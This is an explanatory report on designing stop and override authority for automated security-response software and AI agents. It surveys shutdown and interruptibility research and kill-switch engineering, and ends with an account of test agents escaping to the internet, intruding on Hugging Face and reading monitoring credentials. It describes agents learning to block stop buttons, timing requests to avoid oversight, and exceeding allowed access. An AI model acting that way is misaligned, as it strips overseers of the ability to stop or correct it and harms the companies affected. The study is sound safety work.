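Who has authority depends on what the system must detect and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on the time available. The Patriot crew had about as little time as the pilots over Überlingen, but after the accidents aviation gave more authority to the machine, while the Defense Science Board wanted to give more to people. TCAS measures where the other aircraft is, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, whereas Patriot had to infer what an object was and nobody could undo a launch.

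Isolating a laptop is more like emergency cooling, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Detection is more like Patriot's, because the software has to infer from file changes or logins whether someone is an intruder. Isolating the file server relies on the same uncertain detection, but a mistake there does much more harm, so the company finds it hard to decide who should act first.

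Investigators examine accidents, so official reports cover more harmful human interventions than successful ones. An event in which operators correctly stop a false injection, as at Salem, leads to a short notice rather than a presidential commission. The cases show how authority can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often people are right to override a machine.

### What containment can borrow

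The nuclear rule suggests that a company should plan for a period in which nobody answers. The length of this period should be based on slow responses rather than average ones. If the manager takes 20 minutes on average, and her chance of answering is the same each minute until she does, she will take more than an hour about one time in 20. Backups, barriers between parts of the network and automatic restrictions should therefore be able to limit an intrusion for at least an hour without her. The company should also rehearse with a fault in the response software, the kind of case that Salem's simulator left out.

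Überlingen is also relevant when the software isolates a workstation again just after the manager has reconnected it. In aviation, the automated instruction takes priority. A better rule here would let the manager's decision stand unless the software finds new evidence, because she may have reconnected the workstation after a colleague explained the activity. The same problem arises if the company's software and an outside provider both respond to an intrusion. One might move a service to a backup server just as the other isolates that server, so the company needs to decide beforehand whose action has priority.

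A limit on automatic laptop isolations works like a trading limit. The system that carries out the isolations should enforce it, since only displaying it on a dashboard would repeat Knight's mistake. But an attacker who knows that the limit is 20 an hour could trigger 20 false alarms and then attack another machine, so the system should also urgently alert a person when the limit is reached.

Patriot's broad criteria resemble those of a detector that a vendor has tuned for all its customers. A company can narrow the detector's criteria by adding information about its own systems, such as planned file transfers. It should also tell the people who approve containment which harmless activities the software has wrongly flagged as attacks, a warning the Patriot crews never received.

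### What does not carry over

Auto GCAS can wait until the last instant to act because it can calculate when that is. Nobody can predict whether an intruder will start encrypting files in two minutes or two weeks, so a company that tries to act at the last moment will often act too late.

False alarms are also a much bigger problem. In the earlier example of the company with 400 machines, the detector made 288,000 checks a month, and one coincided with a real intrusion. With only one error per 20,000 checks, the rate at which Patriot units mistakenly engaged friendly flights, it would still isolate about 14 clean machines for every compromised one. A flight and a check are different units, but the comparison shows how rare errors must be before a company can give its software the authority of a reactor's protection system.

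ONR's rule that people can't switch off a working safety system depends on the same point. A false alarm about the file server may last as long as the harmless file transfer that caused it. If nobody could cancel the isolation while the alarm continued, the Singapore office might be without its files all day.

Security response differs from these fields mainly in having an adversary who can adapt to the defences. An intruder can stay just below the detector's threshold, or cause false alarms until the company turns automatic containment off. The terrain on an F-16's map and a leaking valve can't adapt in this way. Patriot crews did face an enemy, but the enemy played no part in the mistake in the Tornado case.

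Because the manager's override belongs to an account, an intruder who steals her password can also use it to cancel an isolation. In an F-16, by contrast, the person who overrides the recovery is in the cockpit and will die if the decision is wrong. The company should require a second proof of identity for cancelling containment, from a device that does not depend on the network under attack.

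## The theory of machines that accept interruption

When a pilot overrides an F-16's recovery system, the system yields control and behaves the same way on the next flight. Response software that learns from its results or plans several steps ahead might behave differently after an override, because each override lowers the score its designers built it to raise. A company that uses such software needs interruptibility, which means that people can pause, redirect or stop the system and that it does not learn or act to prevent them from doing so.

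### Why a system may favour staying on

In this field, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score well, and it "prefers" an outcome if its choices consistently favour that outcome. The word implies no feelings. An agent may prefer staying on simply because it scores nothing once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that plans well enough may therefore disable its off switch even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

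A learning agent can come to prevent interruption by accident. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) imagine a robot whose operator sometimes presses a stop button to prevent an accident. In one trial, the robot happens to block the way to the button. Nobody can interrupt it, so it works for longer and earns more reward, and its training then favours blocking the way. The robot doesn't need to know what the button does, since locking a door by chance would have the same effect.

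Containment software could similarly learn to hold its requests until night, when the manager is asleep. Suppose it earns a point for every isolation that goes ahead, and she has ten minutes to veto each one. If the software varies the timing of its requests, it will earn more from those it sends while she is asleep.

Riedl and Harrison explain why simple remedies fail. Hiding the button doesn't work if the agent can infer that it exists or block it by chance. Pausing learning during an interruption still leaves the agent with less total reward. Extra reward can make up for the loss, but designers must get the amount right, because too little leaves the agent with a reason to avoid interruption and too much gives it a reason to seek interruption.

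The problem does not arise if learning ends before the interruptions begin. In Riedl and Harrison's simulation, a trained robot scored 9,967 points without interruptions. When interruptions began after training, its score fell to 5,655, but it did not disable the button. A company could likewise freeze its software before installing it, but the software could not then learn from new attacks.

Training may also leave open what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any scoring of outcomes that fits its training. For every scoring that favours shutting down in a new situation, another swaps the score for being off with the score for some state the agent can keep returning to. An agent with the swapped scores stays on if it is patient enough.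 If there are nine such states, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these scorings are equally likely, because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This argument is convincing for requests that resemble the training examples, but less so if training included hardly any shutdown requests. In tests, some current models have interfered with their own shutdown, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this.

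### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the trip earns nothing. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The interruptions have taught it to avoid the more important job, even though it has not resisted anyone.

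Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it no longer looks like part of the task. The interruption signal *I* is 1 when, for example, an operator has pressed the button, and 0 when there is no reason to interrupt. The agent obeys the signal with probability *θ*. When it obeys, it follows a replacement policy, π_INT, which might tell it to stop moving or step back from a cliff. If π(*a*) is the probability that the agent would normally choose action *a*, the probability that it now does so is

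*θI* · π_INT(*a*) + (1 − *θI*) · π(*a*).

An agent that always obeyed interruptions might never explore some situations and so never learn how to act in them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let *θ*, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, start below 1 and rise towards it.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any signal and any replacement policy, some schedule for raising *θ* to 1 lets the agent's own policy eventually become as good as the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again. Interruptions can affect which situations the agent experiences, but they don't bias its choices in the long run.

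Whether a learning method meets this definition depends on how it estimates future reward. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Each step brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, and the method then moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* · (the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for any action *a*′)
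- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much future reward counts. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will take the best action next, so the estimate does not fall when an operator forces a worse one. Sarsa uses the forced action in its estimate, so it assigns lower values to situations where operators often interrupt.

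Orseau and Armstrong use an example like this one to prove that Sarsa can fail. A robot can stay in a shed and earn 0.9 per step, or go back and forth between the shed and a yard and earn 1 per step. An interruption in the yard forces an action that earns nothing. With *γ* = 0.5, going back and forth is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying in the shed is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect on at least half of the visits to the yard, going there is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay in the shed, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning continues to value the yard as if it would never be interrupted again. Changing Sarsa slightly, so that it calculates its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one, makes it safe.

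The result for Q-learning depends on how the interruption happens. If someone picks the robot up and carries it inside, Q-learning records that trips in the rain earn no reward, and the original problem returns. The manager's veto should therefore make the response software take an action of its own, such as withdrawing the request. If the software instead records the veto as a failed isolation, it can learn to avoid the manager.

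The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which no company would allow on its live network. But Orseau and Armstrong show that even an idealised agent, able to learn any environment that follows fixed computable rules, can satisfy a weaker version of the definition. Great intelligence alone therefore does not make an agent resist interruption. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

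The gradual rise of *θ* adds a little stop latency. Under the schedule for the idealised agent, *θ* = 1 − 1/ln(*t* + 1), the agent ignores the signal on about 14 per cent of steps after 1,000 steps and 7 per cent after a million. Whether it obeys is drawn at random again at each step, so after a million steps a continuous signal takes effect after about 1.1 steps on average. If each step isolates a machine, the software will occasionally isolate one more before it stops. Riedl and Harrison object that designers have to find a suitable schedule by experiment, which limits the method's use.

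One proposal is for the stop button to halt the physical robot but connect its software to a simulation, where it keeps working and earning reward. The agent then never experiences a loss from the button. But it may learn to avoid the button if the simulation is noticeably harder than reality, or to seek it if the simulation is noticeably easier. For a security agent, the simulation would need to be a convincing copy of a company's network, including an intruder, which would be difficult to build.

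Safe interruptibility has a drawback for containment. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the correct reward, so the agent learns nothing about the task from an interruption. If the manager stops the agent from isolating the file server every Friday because of a scheduled transfer, a safely interruptible agent with the wrong reward will propose isolating the server again the following Friday.

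### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person's decision as information. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and being off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is uncertain about *U*.

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs. Switching off gives 0, so the best the robot can do alone is max(E[*U*], 0). A person who never makes a mistake allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average is at least max(E[*U*], 0), and it is higher if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

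Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more, because the person prevents the harmful action.

The original game has no penalty for waiting. If we add one, the robot should defer as long as the penalty is less than 4, which is the probability that the action is harmful times the harm it would do, or (1 − *p*)*F* in the earlier formula for the break-even waiting time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a penalty for communication and prove that a robot certain of the person's wishes then never defers, even if she makes no mistakes. Their penalty depends on the number and length of messages, but doesn't grow while the robot waits for an answer.

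Mistakes by the person also reduce the advantage. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

If the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 4 and the largest tolerable loss from waiting falls to 2. At 40 per cent, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so even an instant answer brings no benefit. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would on its own.

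Real approvers may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Bono's analysts agreed with 88 per cent of correct "malicious" verdicts and 54 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, deferring is worth about 3.1 in this example, which leaves room for a loss of up to 1.1 from waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about its task, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so they argue that it would be irresponsible to offer her one. They also analyse an adult who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

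Δ = *σ*² · E[*s*] − |*μ*| · P(*C*),

where *s* is how sharply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track *U*. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it equally often but at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot very uncertain so that it will defer lowers its value, because it then ignores good evidence about what people want. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. Response software with exaggerated uncertainty would send the manager many requests that it could have settled correctly itself.

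Later work complicates the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines how good the action is. Benavoli and colleagues criticise it for modelling human error with an irrational person who always chooses the worse option. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each have information the other lacks, and giving either of them more can make the AI wait more or less often. A better detector will therefore not necessarily make response software wait for the manager more often.

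In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### Corrigibility

*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the AI safety research institute MIRI, presents Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility, a broader problem that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. As Thorstad summarises it, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

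These conditions require more than obeying a stop button. Suppose an update to the company's response software disconnects the manager's stop control. Software that only obeys commands would keep running, and she would discover the fault only when she needed the control. Corrigible software would report the fault to her or repair it.

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that is indifferent to being switched off. If staying on is worth 10 to it and being off is worth 4, the designers add 6 to the value of being off. The agent then gains nothing by preventing a shutdown or by keeping the switch working, so it may let the switch break if maintaining it takes any effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say such an agent is at best indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The robot in their own model has an incentive to keep the switch, but only while it treats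 the person's judgement as reliable.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines the difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It presents three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict.

His agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. With ordinary expected values, the difficulty is easy to see. Let *V* be the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, *W* the value if someone does, and *q* the probability of a press. Its expected value is

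*V* − *q*(*V* − *W*).

The agent does better by lowering *q* if *V* is larger than *W*, and by raising *q* if *W* is larger. It has a reason to interfere unless the two are exactly equal.

Thornley's proof relies on weaker assumptions than this calculation. As Thorstad sets them out, the agent's preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, and they are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes and is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of what follows.

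Another of the theorems shows why such preferences are hard to avoid. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

Patience makes the conflict worse. According to an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every hour it is on and nothing when it is off. If it values each hour at 90 per cent of the one before, staying on is worth 10, and manipulating the button to cut the chance of shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent is worth 4. At 99 per cent, staying on is worth 100, and the same manipulation is worth 40.

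As a remedy, Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent still prefers a good hour of work to a bad hour, but has no preference between two good hours and one bad hour. It therefore has no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could affect how long a run lasted. Training reduced the reward for repeating the same length. The agents learned to vary the length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

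Thorstad objects that this can be very wasteful. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent would always choose the long run, but a neutral one would choose each half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure would still rate the neutral agent as perfectly useful, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. A containment agent that needed another 20 minutes to remove an intruder from the last two machines might likewise stop early for no good reason.

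*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a more unusual remedy, giving the AI the main goal of being turned off. An AI that became capable enough to disable its safeguards would then use that ability to shut itself down, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. One danger is that the AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

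Thorstad also questions how much Thornley's theorem proves about real shutdown requests. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to whether it had defied them, so Thornley's last assumption would be false.

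This reply shifts the question to whether training can reliably produce an agent that cares about such requests. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad responds that disobedience in small matters is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe, and that anyone who fears the latter needs to give an argument for that fear. This is a convincing criticism of arguments for extreme risk, but a company also needs its software to stop in ordinary cases where the reason may not be obvious to the software.

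Stolen passwords add another difficulty. Software that obeys commands because they are good evidence of what its manager wants has reason to disobey one that seems to come from an intruder, though this could be a false alarm.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose that an agent should put compliance before everything else it values. A large finite bonus for obeying does not guarantee this. If obeying a stop command earns 100 and each completed task earns 10, an agent that expects to finish five more tasks will stop, because continuing would earn only 50, but one that expects to finish 11 will continue. A bigger bonus only raises the threshold. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer tell a good task from a poor one.

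Their solution is to give each option separate scores for compliance and tasks, and to compare them in lexicographic order. The agent first compares how well its options comply with the command, and compares their task scores only if compliance is equal. After a stop command, stopping with no tasks done scores (1, 0) and continuing through 11 tasks scores (0, 110), so the agent stops however many tasks remain. If nobody has given a stop command, the agent uses task scores to choose among the options that keep it on.

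The preference must also depend on the current command. If the training examples don't record whether the person wanted the agent on or off, the agent will learn whichever preference is more common in the data. If response software is trained mostly on nights when nobody wanted to stop it, it could learn to prefer staying on even after a stop command. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ordering in and learning only the value of the tasks, but they leave how to build it in to future work.

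An absolute rule can cause trouble under uncertainty. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that "shut down when told" largely avoids this problem because the instruction is clear. Their argument holds if the command is certain to arrive and to be genuine. But if commands sometimes get lost, an agent that puts obeying them above everything else might spend all its time checking for new ones, since no amount of useful work would outweigh a tiny chance of missing one.

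Giving the manager's command absolute priority protects her from software that overestimates its own judgement, but it makes a stolen password more dangerous. The system therefore has to check her identity before the command reaches the agent, so that the agent never has to judge whether she meant it.

### Where delay and safe states enter

In the off-switch game, the person answers at once and her answer takes effect at once. The game therefore does not model the manager's 39-minute sign-off delay or her 14-minute stop latency. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave time out of their analysis.

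*Human Control* (2023) comes closer to representing stop latency because it separates the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. The system counts as shut down only when it and any subagents (agents working under it) are off. In the earlier example, the response software could obey the manager at 2:50 but not count as shut down while the isolations it had started were still running. In the model, the AI also makes an earlier decision that can influence what the person orders, so it could manipulate the person into giving the wrong command and then obey it.

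The theory also tends to treat being off as safe. The off-switch game sets the value of being off at 0. This doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the differences between options, but it can hide large losses. The values below are invented for the file server and produce the same differences as the game above.

| Choice | Real intruder (probability 0.6) | False alert (probability 0.4) | Average |
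|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | −5 | −10 | −7 |
| Leave connected | −15 | 0 | −9 |
| A perfect manager decides at once | −5 | 0 | −3 |

Isolating the server at once is 2 better than leaving it connected, and deferring is 6 better, as before. But leaving it connected, which happens when the software is off, now has the worst average of the three.

The result for deferring assumes that the manager answers. Suppose she answers with probability *q*, and the software otherwise leaves the server connected. Ignoring the cost of the wait itself, asking her is better than isolating at once only if *q* is more than one third. If the software isolates the server when she doesn't answer, asking her is better at any *q* above zero, and only the cost of waiting counts against it. The timeout default, which the game leaves out, can therefore matter more than whether the software is willing to defer.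 (Scerri and colleagues' transfer-of-control strategies do include it.)

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a stop command with absolute priority needs an environment that can cope with the stop. An aircraft can lose its autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over. If the manager switches off the response software at 2:50 and goes back to bed, nobody takes over its work. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

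Advance notice could make some interruptions safer. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that operators interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, or warn before an interruption. Such an agent should not resist, but should prepare its work to limit the damage. They say this may need a completely different solution, because their safely interruptible agent behaves as if it will never be interrupted again.

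Their replacement policy does offer a way to handle a stop without notice, because it can be any behaviour the designers choose, not only switching off. When stopped, containment software could start no new isolations, keep blocking the connections it has already identified as hostile, and call the manager's deputy. This would stop it spreading disruption through the company without reconnecting the intruder.

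## How a running AI agent is stopped

A replacement policy can keep an intruder's connections blocked after someone stops the containment software, but only if the company has a reliable way to impose it. Building one is partly an engineering problem. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and examined those where a stop was possible but nobody made one. In the cases involving AI agents, what was missing was usually the technical means to stop them.

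### Stopping an agent from outside its reasoning

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the results so far, then requests an action, such as running a command. The harness runs the command and returns the result, and the loop repeats. If the manager types "stop" into the conversation, the model may not read her message until the current command finishes, and the message stops the agent only if the model complies.

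The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors, includes a principle of interruptibility. Under this principle, developers should build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system that runs the agent. The harness can then refuse to run the next command, or the operating system can end the agent's program, regardless of the model's reasoning. The statement cites advice from Singapore's government that kill switches should run on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with.

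Containment software especially needs this separation because it could lock the manager out by mistake. Her stop control should therefore use an account and a network connection that the software has no permission to change.

An outside control can also act before anyone notices a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay only for attempts that the check recognises.

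### From slowing down to undoing

Switching an agent off completely may not be necessary. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's "containment ladder", which first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. The table lists more steps, with times that are rough estimates for ordinary systems.

| Step | What it halts | How quickly | What may keep running |
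|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Actions above a set rate | From the next action | The agent, at a lower rate |
| Pause | New actions | When the current action ends | Queued jobs and sub-agents |
| Redirect | The current plan | When the model next reads its instructions | Work that the new instruction doesn't mention |
| Isolate | Network traffic to and from the agent | Seconds | The agent itself, and outside services completing its earlier requests |
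| Revoke credentials | Actions that need those credentials | Seconds to hours | Open sessions and work under other accounts |
| Terminate | The agent's own program | Seconds | Sub-agents on other machines and scheduled jobs |
| Reverse the effects | Continuing harm from past actions | Minutes to days | Effects that nobody can undo, such as copied data |

Suppose the response software has sent 30 isolation orders to a service that carries them out one at a time. Pausing the software doesn't recall those orders, so the manager also has to cancel the ones still in the queue. If she only wants the software to leave the file server alone, she can redirect it and let it continue with the workstations. But redirection works only if the model follows her new instruction, so the harness should also block any action against the server.

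Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. If a login token is valid for an hour and services accept it without checking with the system that issued it, the agent can keep using the token until it expires. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies warns of a similar problem with stored permission decisions and recommends checking authorisation at every request.

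Sub-agents are harder to stop because the manager may not know where they are. The guidance would prohibit agents from delegating tasks without an expiry time, unless someone has approved the delegation. If a sub-agent's permissions expire after five minutes unless the control system renews them, the sub-agent loses access within five minutes of the last renewal, even if the stop command never reaches it. The blocks it has placed on an intruder should not expire at the same time.

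Reversing the effects of an agent's actions is a separate job from stopping the agent. Bengio and colleagues assign this job to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, and mention a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. The agent may not be able to undo its actions itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not reverse the removal.

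### Stop categories and safe states

Engineers who design factory machines have long had to decide what condition a stop should leave behind. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- **Category 0:** cut power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a stop under power, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a stop and leave the power on.

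Cutting the power immediately (category 0) can be the wrong choice. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes without power, though its motor could brake it in seconds, and a lifting magnet drops its load when it loses power. Category 0 is better if a machine stops quickly by itself or if its controls may be faulty, because a controlled stop depends on those controls. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

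An AI agent needs computing time and credentials to act, as a machine needs power. A category 0 stop terminates the agent or revokes its credentials partway through a task. In a category 1 stop, the agent reaches a safe point before losing access. In a category 2 stop, it starts nothing new but keeps the access it needs to maintain existing blocks or resume work.

Suppose the software is isolating part of the network by changing six firewalls, and the manager triggers a category 0 stop after three. The intruder can still use the other three routes, while employees have lost their connections through the first three. If the software has also blocked all traffic to a machine but not yet added the exception for security staff, the stop leaves them locked out.

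A category 1 stop would either finish all six changes or undo the first three. The right choice depends on whether the alert is real, so the stop control should let the manager choose between finishing, undoing and holding, with a default in case she doesn't choose. Holding may be the worst option if the network is half isolated, although it sounds the most cautious.

Databases group changes into transactions and cancel an unfinished transaction if the program making it disappears, so terminating an agent during a single transaction is usually harmless. But an agent moving 100,000 customer records might use 100 transactions of 1,000 records each. If someone terminates it after 40, the completed transactions remain in place, leaving 40,000 customers in the new system and 60,000 in the old one. A category 1 stop would let the agent finish the current batch, record which customers had moved,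 and make sure that staff could still find every customer's record.

A controlled stop is risky if the agent is causing the harm, because the access it needs to finish safely also lets it do more damage. A separate program can carry out the final steps instead, with permission for nothing else and a deadline after which the system cuts all access. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, also sets a deadline. It signals a program to finish and, by default, forcibly ends it if it is still running after 30 seconds. If an intruder has taken control of the agent, the company should cut access at once and have people repair the half-finished work.

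IEC 60204-1 also requires that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine by itself. Likewise, lifting a pause on the response software should not release 30 old isolation orders, because the manager may have reconnected some of the workstations during the pause.

### How much an agent does before it stops

The number of actions that unwanted activity can include before it ends is approximately

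exposure = *N* × *r* × (*D* + *S*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *r* is the number of actions each takes per minute. *D* is the detection time, measured here from the first unwanted action to someone's decision to stop, so it includes any investigation. *S* is the stop latency. The table assumes that each agent acts ten times a minute.

| Detection time | Stop latency | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
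|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 650 | 65,000 |
| 60 minutes | 6 seconds | 601 | 60,100 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 | 10,100 |

If detection takes an hour, replacing a five-minute switch with a six-second one prevents only 8 per cent of the actions. Cutting detection to ten minutes prevents 77 per cent, even with the slow switch. The switch matters more once detection is fast. If an automatic monitor orders a stop within six seconds, each agent takes 51 actions with the slow switch and two with the fast one.

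Deciding to act can account for most of the delay, even when the danger is in plain sight. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the foot of a Massachusetts subway escalator in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, although a marked stop button was within reach the whole time.

Stop latency can also grow with the number of agents. If the manager has to stop 100 agents one at a time and each takes 30 seconds, the last one stops after 50 minutes. The agents carry out about 25,000 actions in that time, compared with 500 if a single command stops them all in 30 seconds. If the agents also start three sub-agents a minute, she will never catch up, because she stops only two a minute. She should therefore block new launches before stopping the running agents.

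The formula counts all actions equally, but one action that deletes the backups can do more damage than thousands of searches. The formula is therefore best for comparing ways to stop the same system.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, each company had to stop the activity with only partial information about it. The dates and times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

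| July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert |
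| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the compromise. In a statement published on a Thursday, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday or later, detection came more than 40 hours after the first loss of data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

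OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure. They closed the route in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. This ended the intrusion without requiring them to know who was responsible, but they could not stop the intruding agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI did not link the agents to the intrusion until four days after the public disclosure.

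Hugging Face's log of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events. According to Perez, about 700 agents took part, which gives an average of about 24 events per agent. Multiplying one busy agent's rate by 700 would have greatly overestimated the activity, because agents may spend much of their time reasoning or waiting, and not all run at once.

The log was still too long for people to read quickly. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack material. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. A company that plans to use AI to investigate an intrusion should test beforehand whether the model will accept attack material.

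OpenAI's records support the case for faster detection. About eleven and a half days passed between the agents' renewed internet access and the alert on 19 July, but only five hours and 34 minutes passed between that alert and the first stop. An instant response to the alert would have shortened the total time from renewed access to first stop by about 2 per cent, and would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

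Those five and a half hours still mattered to OpenAI, because at 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Operators should keep the credentials for monitoring and stopping agents where the agents can't reach them, because otherwise a control that is independent of the agents may not stay that way.

Earlier alerts had not led to a lasting stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a test run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came back online, agents reached the internet through it. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the agents'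 communication with one another mattered. A stop gives people time to find the cause, but the problem can return if they restart before finding the whole cause.

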